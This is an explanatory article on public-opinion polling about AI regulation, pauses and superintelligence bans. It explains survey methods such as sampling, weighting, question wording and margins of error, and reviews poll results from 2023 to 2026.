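# Polling on public support for AI regulation, pausing AI and banning superintelligence

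## How a poll on AI policy produces its number

Since 2023, polling organisations have asked the public, most often in the United States, what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their questions are general, such as whether the government should regulate AI companies and how strictly. Some are about a pause, a temporary halt to developing some or all advanced AI systems, or about a ban on superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others are about a particular bill. Polling on the subject picked up in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Within two weeks, the polling firm YouGov had asked 20,810 Americans about the idea.

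Majorities usually favor caution on AI, but their size varies a great deal. A figure such as "65% support a pause" depends on the pollster's decisions about which people to ask, how much weight to give each person's answer, how to word the question, which answers to offer and what to publish. Any one of these decisions can shift the result by more than the reported margin of error.

### Choosing the people

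Most online polls use one of two kinds of panel. A probability panel consists of people the pollster picked at random, so each had a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who may have joined through a social media advertisement or a website that pays people to take surveys.

The research institute NORC at the University of Chicago runs AmeriSpeak, a probability panel. NORC draws households at random from a list covering about 97% of US households and approaches them by mail, email, telephone and in person. For each poll by AP-NORC, its joint centre with the Associated Press, it draws a random set of panel members. For the July 2026 poll, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7% among invited members, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. So even a probability panel involves a good deal of self-selection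 after the random draw.

In tests, probability panels have been more accurate than opt-in samples. In 2021 Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, with about 5,000 people in each, and compared the answers on 28 items with official statistics. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points. The opt-in samples did better on one item, turnout in the 2020 election. All three probability panels overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically engaged people are more likely to join them.

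Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "Yes" whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, an average of 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, against 1% to 2% on the probability panels. These answers distort AI polls more when few people hold the view in question. If 8 respondents in 100 say yes to everything and 60% of the rest support safety tests for AI, the poll will report 63% support. If only 2% of the rest believe that chatbots are conscious, the poll will report about 10%, and most of that will come from the people who say yes to everything. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes a real case in which an opt-in YouGov poll suggested that a substantial share of young Americans held antisemitic views, and Pew's probability panel then found that very few young people denied the Holocaust.

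A newer worry is that chatbots are answering the surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood argued in 2025 that language models are a potential existential threat to online survey research. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that he had conflated people who get help from a chatbot with programs that join a panel and answer on their own, and had not shown the second happening at scale. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a platform that recruits survey volunteers. The best direct evidence so far supports them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions and found AI help in 1% of them, with no detectable rise over more than three years. But the study covered only ChatGPT, and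 Prolific is among the better platforms. Political pollsters often buy respondents elsewhere.

### Weighting the answers

A panel's respondents never exactly match the country's makeup, so pollsters weight their answers. If men make up 40% of respondents but 49% of adults, each man's answer counts as 49/40, or about 1.2 answers, and each woman's as 51/60, or 0.85. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. The YouGov poll on AI that CBS News (2026) published used nearly the same factors. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, also weights by whether respondents passed attention checks (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

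Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses, such as age, schooling and vote. If people who volunteer for online surveys use chatbots more than others of the same age, schooling and vote, a weighted opt-in poll will still lean towards the opinions of chatbot users. Pew could detect errors of this kind for turnout and smoking because official figures exist for both, but there is no official figure for support for an AI pause.

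The word "representative" deserves some suspicion for the same reason. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) warns journalists that people use it to defend poor polls. Academic work has the problem too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples but did not use the term consistently.

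### Wording the question

Framing is the effect that the facts, arguments and words in a question have on its answers. For example, a poll could ask "Should the government pause work on AI, which could escape human control?" or "Should the government pause work on AI, which helps doctors find cancer?" Both questions are about the same policy, but they would probably get different results. A pollster can measure the difference with a split-sample test, which randomly assigns each respondent one of the wordings. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond the margin of error comes from the wording.

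Priming is the effect of earlier questions or information on later answers. A pollster might ask "How worried are you that AI will take your job?" and then "Should AI development slow down?" The second question is neutral on its own, so a reader needs the whole questionnaire to detect priming.

Poll results also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is in a survey. Some people who say yes to "Do you agree that AI companies should have to pass a safety test?" would also have agreed that companies should be free to release what they like. Pollsters usually address this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or by asking people to choose between two positions instead of asking whether they agree with one.

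### Fixing the answers

A forced-choice question has no middle option. If a poll asks "Should the government speed AI up or slow it down?", someone content with the current pace has to pick a side or skip the question. The result can look like overwhelming support for one side even when many of the people who chose it lean only slightly that way.

If a poll asks "Should Congress ban superintelligence?" and offers "not sure" as an answer, people without a view can choose it, so the shares saying yes and no may both shrink, though not necessarily equally. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% chose "not sure". Seven months later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said too quickly, about 25% about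 right and 8% too slowly, so the three answers covered 97% of adults. The "too quickly" share was almost the same as in the Pew poll, but the other two were larger. Opinion may have changed between the polls. The pattern would also fit if most unsure people, when not offered that answer, split between "about right" and "too slowly".

The order of the answer options also affects the result, since some people take the first one they see. AP-NORC showed half its sample the options in reverse order in *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), and Pew Research Center (2026) rotates them in its questions on AI.

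### Reporting the result

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is likely to move a result. For a share p (written as a fraction) among n people it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within that margin of the true share. Pollsters normally report the margin at p = 0.5, where it is widest. For n = 1,000, the root is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158, and the margin is 3.1 points. For YouGov's sample of 20,810, the margin is 0.7 points. A sample twenty times as large makes the margin only four and a half times smaller, and it does not correct the bias from a slanted question.

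AP-NORC's September 2026 poll had 2,140 respondents, for which the formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reported 2.9. The formula assumes a simple random sample in which everybody counts equally. In a weighted poll some people count for more than others, so the result depends more on which members of underrepresented groups happened to respond. Statisticians call the resulting loss of precision the design effect. A simple random sample of about 1,140 would have a margin of 2.9 points, so weighting and sample design reduced this poll's effective sample size by nearly half. The loss can be larger. AP-NORC (2026) conducted 3,040 interviews in June and reported a margin of 2.8 points, where the formula gives 1.8. Of those interviews, 544 were with people from an earlier survey of Jewish youth, whose answers have to count for much less in a national estimate.

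Other pollsters leave out the design effect. HarrisX (2026) gave a margin of 1.93 points for a weighted poll of 2,569 adults, which is what the formula gives without a design effect. Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, comes with a warning that many published polls understate their margins in this way, so a smaller published margin can mean that the pollster was less careful.

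According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the margin of error applies only to probability samples, because nobody knows a volunteer's chance of being in an opt-in poll. The 4.2-point margin that AIPI reported for 1,007 likely voters rests on the assumption that weighting has made volunteers behave like a random sample. Even for probability polls, the margin covers only random sampling error. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, cites an AAPOR review of the 2020 election polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin, and a proposal from other researchers to double the margin.

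Comparisons need a wider margin than single figures do. For the difference between two separate groups, Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. AP-NORC's July 2026 poll had a margin of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, so a gap between the parties had to exceed about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The same formula works for comparing answers to one question in two different polls. The lead of support over opposition within one poll needs a different formula, because a person who joins one side has often left the other. That margin is 1.96 × √((p₁+p₂−(p₁−p₂)²)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favour and against and n is the number of people polled. With 1,000 people, 45%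 in favour and 38% against, the margin is 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 7-point lead.

Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* says that two election polls are almost never enough to establish a change in the race, and that a series of polls moving in the same direction is better evidence. The question's wording and its place in the questionnaire also have to stay the same from poll to poll.

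### Who runs the polls

ABC News will not consider a poll unless its sponsor, method, full questionnaire and complete results are disclosed (Langer, 2025, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*). Knowing the sponsor matters in AI polling, where sponsors differ widely in what they want.

| Pollster | Sample | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Its own probability panel | Research; takes no policy positions |
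| Gallup | Mainly its own probability panel in the US | Commercial firm; polls on AI with partners such as Bentley University |
| AP-NORC | NORC's probability panel | News agency and research institute; outside funders pay for some polls |
| YouGov | Its own opt-in panel | Commercial firm; media and advocacy groups are among its clients |
| Rethink Priorities | Opt-in online samples | Think tank that works on risks from AI, among other causes |
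| Sentience Institute | Opt-in online samples | Non-profit that studies moral concern for animals and AI |
| AIPI | Opt-in web panels, often of likely voters | Advocacy group that wants stricter AI policy |
| FLI | Online polls; the source of the sample varies | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |

In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI states that one of its aims is to "pressure lawmakers to take action". That does not make its numbers wrong, and AIPI wrote the questions for the California poll in that release with a sceptic of AI regulation. But a group with a cause chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in a press release, and weighting cannot correct for those choices.

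### Do people have opinions on AI policy at all?

Suppose a pollster asks, "Do you favour federal licences for AI models above a set amount of computing power?" Most people have never considered the question, but many will answer anyway. When someone with no prior opinion makes up an answer on the spot, survey researchers call it a non-attitude.

The low-information critique of AI polling starts from how little many respondents know about AI. In March 2026, 34% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" about AI, and 19% said "hardly anything". People rate themselves higher on other scales (70% call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*), but someone can know how to use a chatbot without having weighed a licensing scheme. Respondents who haven't weighed it have little to go on except the question itself, so if the question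 mentions bioweapons, they think about bioweapons. On this view, the poll measures the pollster's choice of considerations, and respondents may no longer hold the same opinion a week later.

The critique is clearly right for some questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, depending on how the pollster asked, so neither figure is a reliable measure of what Americans believe.

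Other answers, though, stay consistent across different wordings and are still informative. In the same review, the share wanting AI development to slow down ranged from 33%, in a poll that also offered the current pace as an option, to 82%, in one that gave brief arguments first. The share wanting it faster was 11% in the first poll and 8% in the second. The wording affects the size of the majority for slowing down, and even whether there is one, but not the finding that more people want AI development slower than want it faster.

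Similar results across different wordings are weaker evidence if the wordings share a slant, and "slow and careful" sounds prudent on nearly any subject. A harder test is to include the downside of caution in the question. A Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) partly did this by asking voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, though the question also mentioned a benefit of caution.

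## Support for AI rules and government oversight, in the United States and abroad

In an October 2026 poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and even people who love the technology (57%) wanted more. Navigator Research, a project that also publishes guidance on political messaging, reported the results in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

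University pollsters tend to ask whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of the 2,980 adults polled by the University of Southern California (USC) in October 2026 thought the government was doing too little. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% chose "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 74% thought the government was not doing enough. These polls differ in wording and method, so their different results are not evidence that opinion changed during the year.

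### Changes over time

Pew has the longest-running unchanged question. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2024 question on confidence in the government and in companies. Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

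| Answer | Pollster | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues | 62% (2024), 67% (February 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
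| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |

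The last three rows all point towards more demand for regulation, but none of the rises is large. Annenberg's could be due to chance, as the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Most of its respondents took part in both waves, and even the average change in each person's own answer does not clearly differ from zero. The same people moved 12 points against new data centres in their area over those four months, so the survey could detect a big shift. Quinnipiac's five-point rise is just enough to rule out chance if its 2025 poll had about the same margin of error as the 2026 one. Navigator's rise would need to be about 4 points to rule out chance, assuming two simple random samples of 1,000 people. Since all three moved the same way, demand has most likely risen modestly from an already high level.

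In 2023, 67% of Pew's respondents were concerned that regulation of generative AI would not go far enough, according to Governing, a magazine on state and local government. A year later, Pew asked about AI in general, and 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans had the same concern about its regulation. Because the questions differed, the lower figures do not show that concern declined.

Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024. Pew also put many of the same questions to people who work on AI. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of these experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. Yet in both groups, more people worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it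 would go too far. This is some evidence against the low-information critique, because the experts should not share the public's support for regulation if that support came only from unfamiliarity with AI.

### Questions that name a cost

Poll respondents can support a rule without accepting any trade-off unless the question includes one. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. The statement gave them little reason to disagree because it mentioned no drawbacks. The 86% therefore includes both people who would insist on an off switch whatever the drawbacks and people who would drop the idea if it delayed a useful product by a month. A question that names a drawback starts to separate these groups, and legislators need to know how many people are in the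 first because real rules involve trade-offs.

The best-known question of this kind comes from a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

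This is stronger evidence than the off-switch result, but weaker than it looks. Most Americans already think AI is advancing too quickly and see slower development as a benefit, so for much of the sample the question included no tradeoff. The choice was also between "maintaining" rules and "reducing" them, so people who like things as they are would choose "maintaining" even if they didn't want new rules.

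More people would mind losing ground to China. In the same Gallup survey, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, a majority supported stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

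The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing, followed by the best arguments from each side, which experts on both sides have checked. Its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results for 1,202 adults. Respondents considered whether to regulate AI that makes decisions about people's lives, for instance in hiring or healthcare. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79% supported making such AI systems pass a government test before use, close to the 81% in the Program's 2024 survey.

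Most people still seem to support regulation after hearing the case against it. But the Maryland sample came from opt-in panels, and its respondents answered after a briefing that most voters will never get. The trade-offs in these polls, such as slower development and a Chinese lead, also affect the country rather than the respondent personally. People might answer differently if regulation meant a more expensive phone plan or a later cancer drug.

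### Government or industry as the rule-maker

In 2023, many voters had no view on who should write AI rules. *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023), from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, shows that Democrats preferred action by Congress by 42% to 22% and Republicans by 43% to 17%. About a third of respondents were undecided.

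AIPI's first poll, which YouGov conducted among 1,001 voters that July, had a similar pattern. In it, 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. But only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, with 14% opposed and 30% unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

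The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll is harder to interpret. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% of 1,481 voters favoured mandatory safety measures with a government board to certify new models, and 24% favoured letting companies regulate themselves. The release describes a forced choice, but the two figures add up to 104%, so at least some respondents must have endorsed both.

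The June 2026 poll did offer a direct choice, and 62% of likely voters preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. AIPI also tested seven other wordings on federal oversight. Support was highest, at 78%, when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support fell to 65% when the alternative was voluntary government review, and to 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models on its own. A majority supported oversight in every wording, but its size depended a good deal on how attractive the alternative was. All eight wordings came from the same advocacy group and went to the same opt-in sample, so they are not independent tests.

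In that poll, young voters seemed lukewarm about regulation, a result to treat with particular caution because the probability panels do not show it. Only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, against 65% of all voters. By contrast, in Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of adults under 30 thought the government had done too little, slightly more than in any other age group. The questions are different, but the sample may also explain part of the conflict, because opt-in samples are least accurate for young adults.

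### Wanting rules from a government few people trust

In Navigator's poll, 66% wanted more regulation, while 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are about right, at least a third of American adults hold both views.

Someone who thinks the government has neglected AI could want more regulation and also doubt that the government will regulate well. Many people also distrust the alternative of leaving AI to companies. Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In the USC survey, which asked specifically about data centre development, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all, and 59% distrusted the national government.

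Confidence in the government to regulate AI also depends on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with February 2026, under Donald Trump. The share of Democrats without confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The overall share rose only five points because these shifts partly offset each other, and both may have little to do with AI.

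The same effect probably influences polls that ask whether the government has done too little, because respondents are partly judging the administration. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to choose "too little" in Annenberg's summer survey and 18 points more likely in USC's. When Navigator asked whether there should be more regulation, the gap was 13 points. In the Maryland survey, which described a specific test that AI programs would have to pass, Republicans (84%) were at least as supportive as Democrats (81%).

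Support shrinks when a question names the government as the regulator. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% thought the US government should create rules for the companies, and 53% wanted companies to draw up shared rules. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so many may want both. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

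Independent experts also came first, with 48%, when Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options. Relying on outside experts seems to resolve the dilemma only partly, because they can test a model but cannot fine a company or block a release unless a government gives them that power. If a poll question leaves out who appoints the "independent experts", respondents can choose them without considering the part of the arrangement they distrust.

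### Comparing countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country: 5.6 in China, 5.5 in the UK, 5.4 in the US, 5.3 in Germany and Brazil, 5.1 in South Africa and 4.8 in India.

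These results are not a reliable ranking of countries, because people in different countries use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents gave every proposal in the survey higher marks, whatever its content, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says, can also affect answers to agree/disagree questions, and there is no reason to expect it to be equally strong everywhere.

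The samples also differ in quality. They came from online panels, which in some countries reach few people with little schooling, so the survey company had to give those few a very large weight. One respondent in India counted as much as 17 average ones. Unequal weights reduce precision, and a common way to approximate the effect is to divide the number of interviews by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights. By this measure, India's 2,060 interviews are about as precise as 310 equally weighted ones, and the UK's 2,029 about as precise as 440, while the US sample loses almost no precision. In India, 53% of respondents also failed a rather demanding attention check, compared with 29% in South Africa.

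"Regulation" also means different things in different places. Germans live under the European Union's AI Act, whereas Americans have no comparable federal law, so a German who sees no need for more rules may still want far stricter ones than an American who does. A German government telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, conducted in June 2023 when the Act was still a proposal, suggests that this matters. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that respondents' support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether they considered the planned EU rules adequate, and on their politics.

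### What people choose when proposals compete

The main part of Lundgren and Tallberg's study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, after a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both.

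The design combined features at random, so a difference in how often people chose safety proposals and innovation proposals must come from the safety or innovation feature itself. The design also cancels out some biases in how people answer. People picked the first proposal 56% of the time, but safety and innovation were equally likely to come first.

Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The gap was only about 3 points for governments over firms, and about the same for international over national rules. These gaps slightly understate the preferences, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not decide the choice. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 12/0.57, or 21 points, so the safety proposal won roughly 60 to 40. By the same calculation, governments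 beat firms by about 53 to 47.

Those margins are much narrower than 80% to 9% in Gallup's question or 62% to 24% in AIPI's. Part of the difference comes from the mix of countries. Part comes from the design, because someone who cares about safety may still choose an innovation proposal for its other features, and an innovation proposal does not necessarily mean fewer safety rules. Careless answers also pull results towards 50 to 50, although the preferences were only slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check. Still, the experiment supports the finding that people put safety ahead of innovation, but it suggests that the preference is moderate for many of them and that people care much less about who writes the rules.

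The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and weakest in India and China, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to write the rules, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards technology firms. International rules were more popular than national ones in five countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. Across all countries combined, people favoured governments over firms to write the rules for policing and warfare, but not for the workplace.

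Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, does not match what Americans want. Their data support this on safety and government authority, but not on international cooperation. They also found that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. This conflicts with the party gaps in US polls less than it seems to, because their measure of ideology used questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, which would not capture a Democrat's reluctance to praise a Republican administration.

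## Support for slowing, pausing and banning advanced AI

Voters can want rules for AI companies without wanting the companies to slow down or stop. Pollsters have also asked about stronger measures, namely slowing AI development, pausing it and banning superintelligence. Each has had majority support in several polls.

### The pace of development

In AIPI's first poll, in July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Sentience Institute also asked about the pace of development that year, in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, but let people answer that the pace was fine. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of adults thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were unsure.

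The extra answer in AIMS, "fine", could explain the whole gap. About 20% of AIPI's voters took neither side, close to the 19% who were unsure in AIMS. If AIMS had not offered "fine", and 23 of the 30 points that answer received had gone to "too fast", the "too fast" total would also have been 72%. That split is hypothetical, and the polls differed in other ways. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults, and wanting a slowdown is not quite the same as finding the pace too fast. On a more detailed version of AIPI's question, 72% favored slowing down and 15% favored faster development, so the added detail may have persuaded some undecided voters to favor faster development without reducing support for slowing down.

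AP-NORC also offered a middle answer in its September 2026 poll. Overall, 64% of respondents chose "too fast", as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow.

Each pollster used a different question and different answer options, so support for slowing AI almost certainly did not fall from 72% to 49% within months and then recover to 64%, as the three figures might suggest. A fairer comparison for AIMS is Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, which also offered four answers. In March 2026 it found 57% for "too fast", 8 points more than AIMS, with 26% for the right pace, 2% for too slowly and 15% not sure. But Pew, which also offered four answers, found 63% for "too fast" only weeks earlier, so pollsters can differ by 6 points even when opinion has had little time to change. The view that AI is moving too fast has probably become more common since 2023,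 but these polls cannot show by how much.

People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want the government to hold it back. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll considered promoting technological innovation a very or extremely important aim for the government's approach to AI. Since 64% thought AI was developing too fast, at least one adult in ten held both views.

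### The pause polls of April 2023

In a poll on 3 April 2023, days after FLI's open letter, YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether respondents would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov (2023) found 69% in favour (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed (4% strongly, 9% somewhat) and 18% unsure.

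Critics objected that the question cited only supporters of the pause, and only their fears. In response, YouGov tested three wordings in a split-sample survey of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments, only the proposal | 57% | 22% |
| The original question | 61% | 19% |
| The original plus critics who said the letter overstated risks and threatened beneficial research | 60% | 20% |

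YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested, but the test was too small to establish that. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error for a difference between two wordings is roughly 7.5 points. The original question got 4 points more support than the bare one, so its true effect could be anywhere from about 3 points less support to 11 or 12 points more, as critics suspected. The effect would have to be about 11 points for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

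Respondents in all three groups had also just answered questions about human extinction, including how likely AI was to cause it. Because everyone got those questions, they cannot bias the comparison in favour of one wording. But they may have raised support in all three groups. They may also have shrunk the difference between the groups, because a warning about "profound risks" adds little for someone who has just considered human extinction.

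Support for a pause under the original wording was 69% in the 3 April poll and 61% in a second poll a few days later, an 8-point drop that is larger than chance would usually produce. The drop may reflect the second poll's different earlier questions, its sample of citizens rather than all adults, or news in the days between. Support differed more between the two polls with the same wording than it did among the three wordings.

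Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the poll on 14 April with 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Elsey and Moss estimated how answers varied with age, sex, education, party and other traits, then used census figures to project the results onto the whole adult population. Their question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

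Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. The neutral answer option probably also reduced support, since lukewarm supporters could choose it, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Among people who took a side, 75% supported the pause in YouGov's balanced version and 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll. A neutral option could cause that difference on its own only if it drew away a larger share of supporters than of opponents.

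Women were more supportive than men, and the oldest respondents appeared to be the most supportive, but there was no clear difference between the parties. The parties did differ clearly when Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, with Democrats the most favourable. They estimated that 70% would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question that January and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Given this 15-point difference in support between two pollsters asking nearly identical questions, the 9-point difference between YouGov's balanced version and Rethink Priorities' poll is not surprising.

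Few of the pause's supporters seem to have expected AI to wipe out humanity soon. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of adults considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Even if everyone in that 22% supported the pause, at least 29 of the 51 percentage points of support came from people who did not think extinction that likely within 50 years. They may have had other harms in mind, or considered a small chance of extinction reason enough to pause. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% of adults chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

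In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The question had no time limit, and Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" might refer to how likely extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious a person feels. In their survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

### Later pause questions

Later pollsters changed what the pause would cover and how long it would last. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause in July and August 2025, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The pause would apply to systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks" and last "until stronger regulations are in place", whereas YouGov had asked about a six-month pause on the broader category of "some kinds of AI development". Verasight's question credited the idea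 to "some experts" and mentioned no critics, a flaw that people had complained about in YouGov's question two years earlier.

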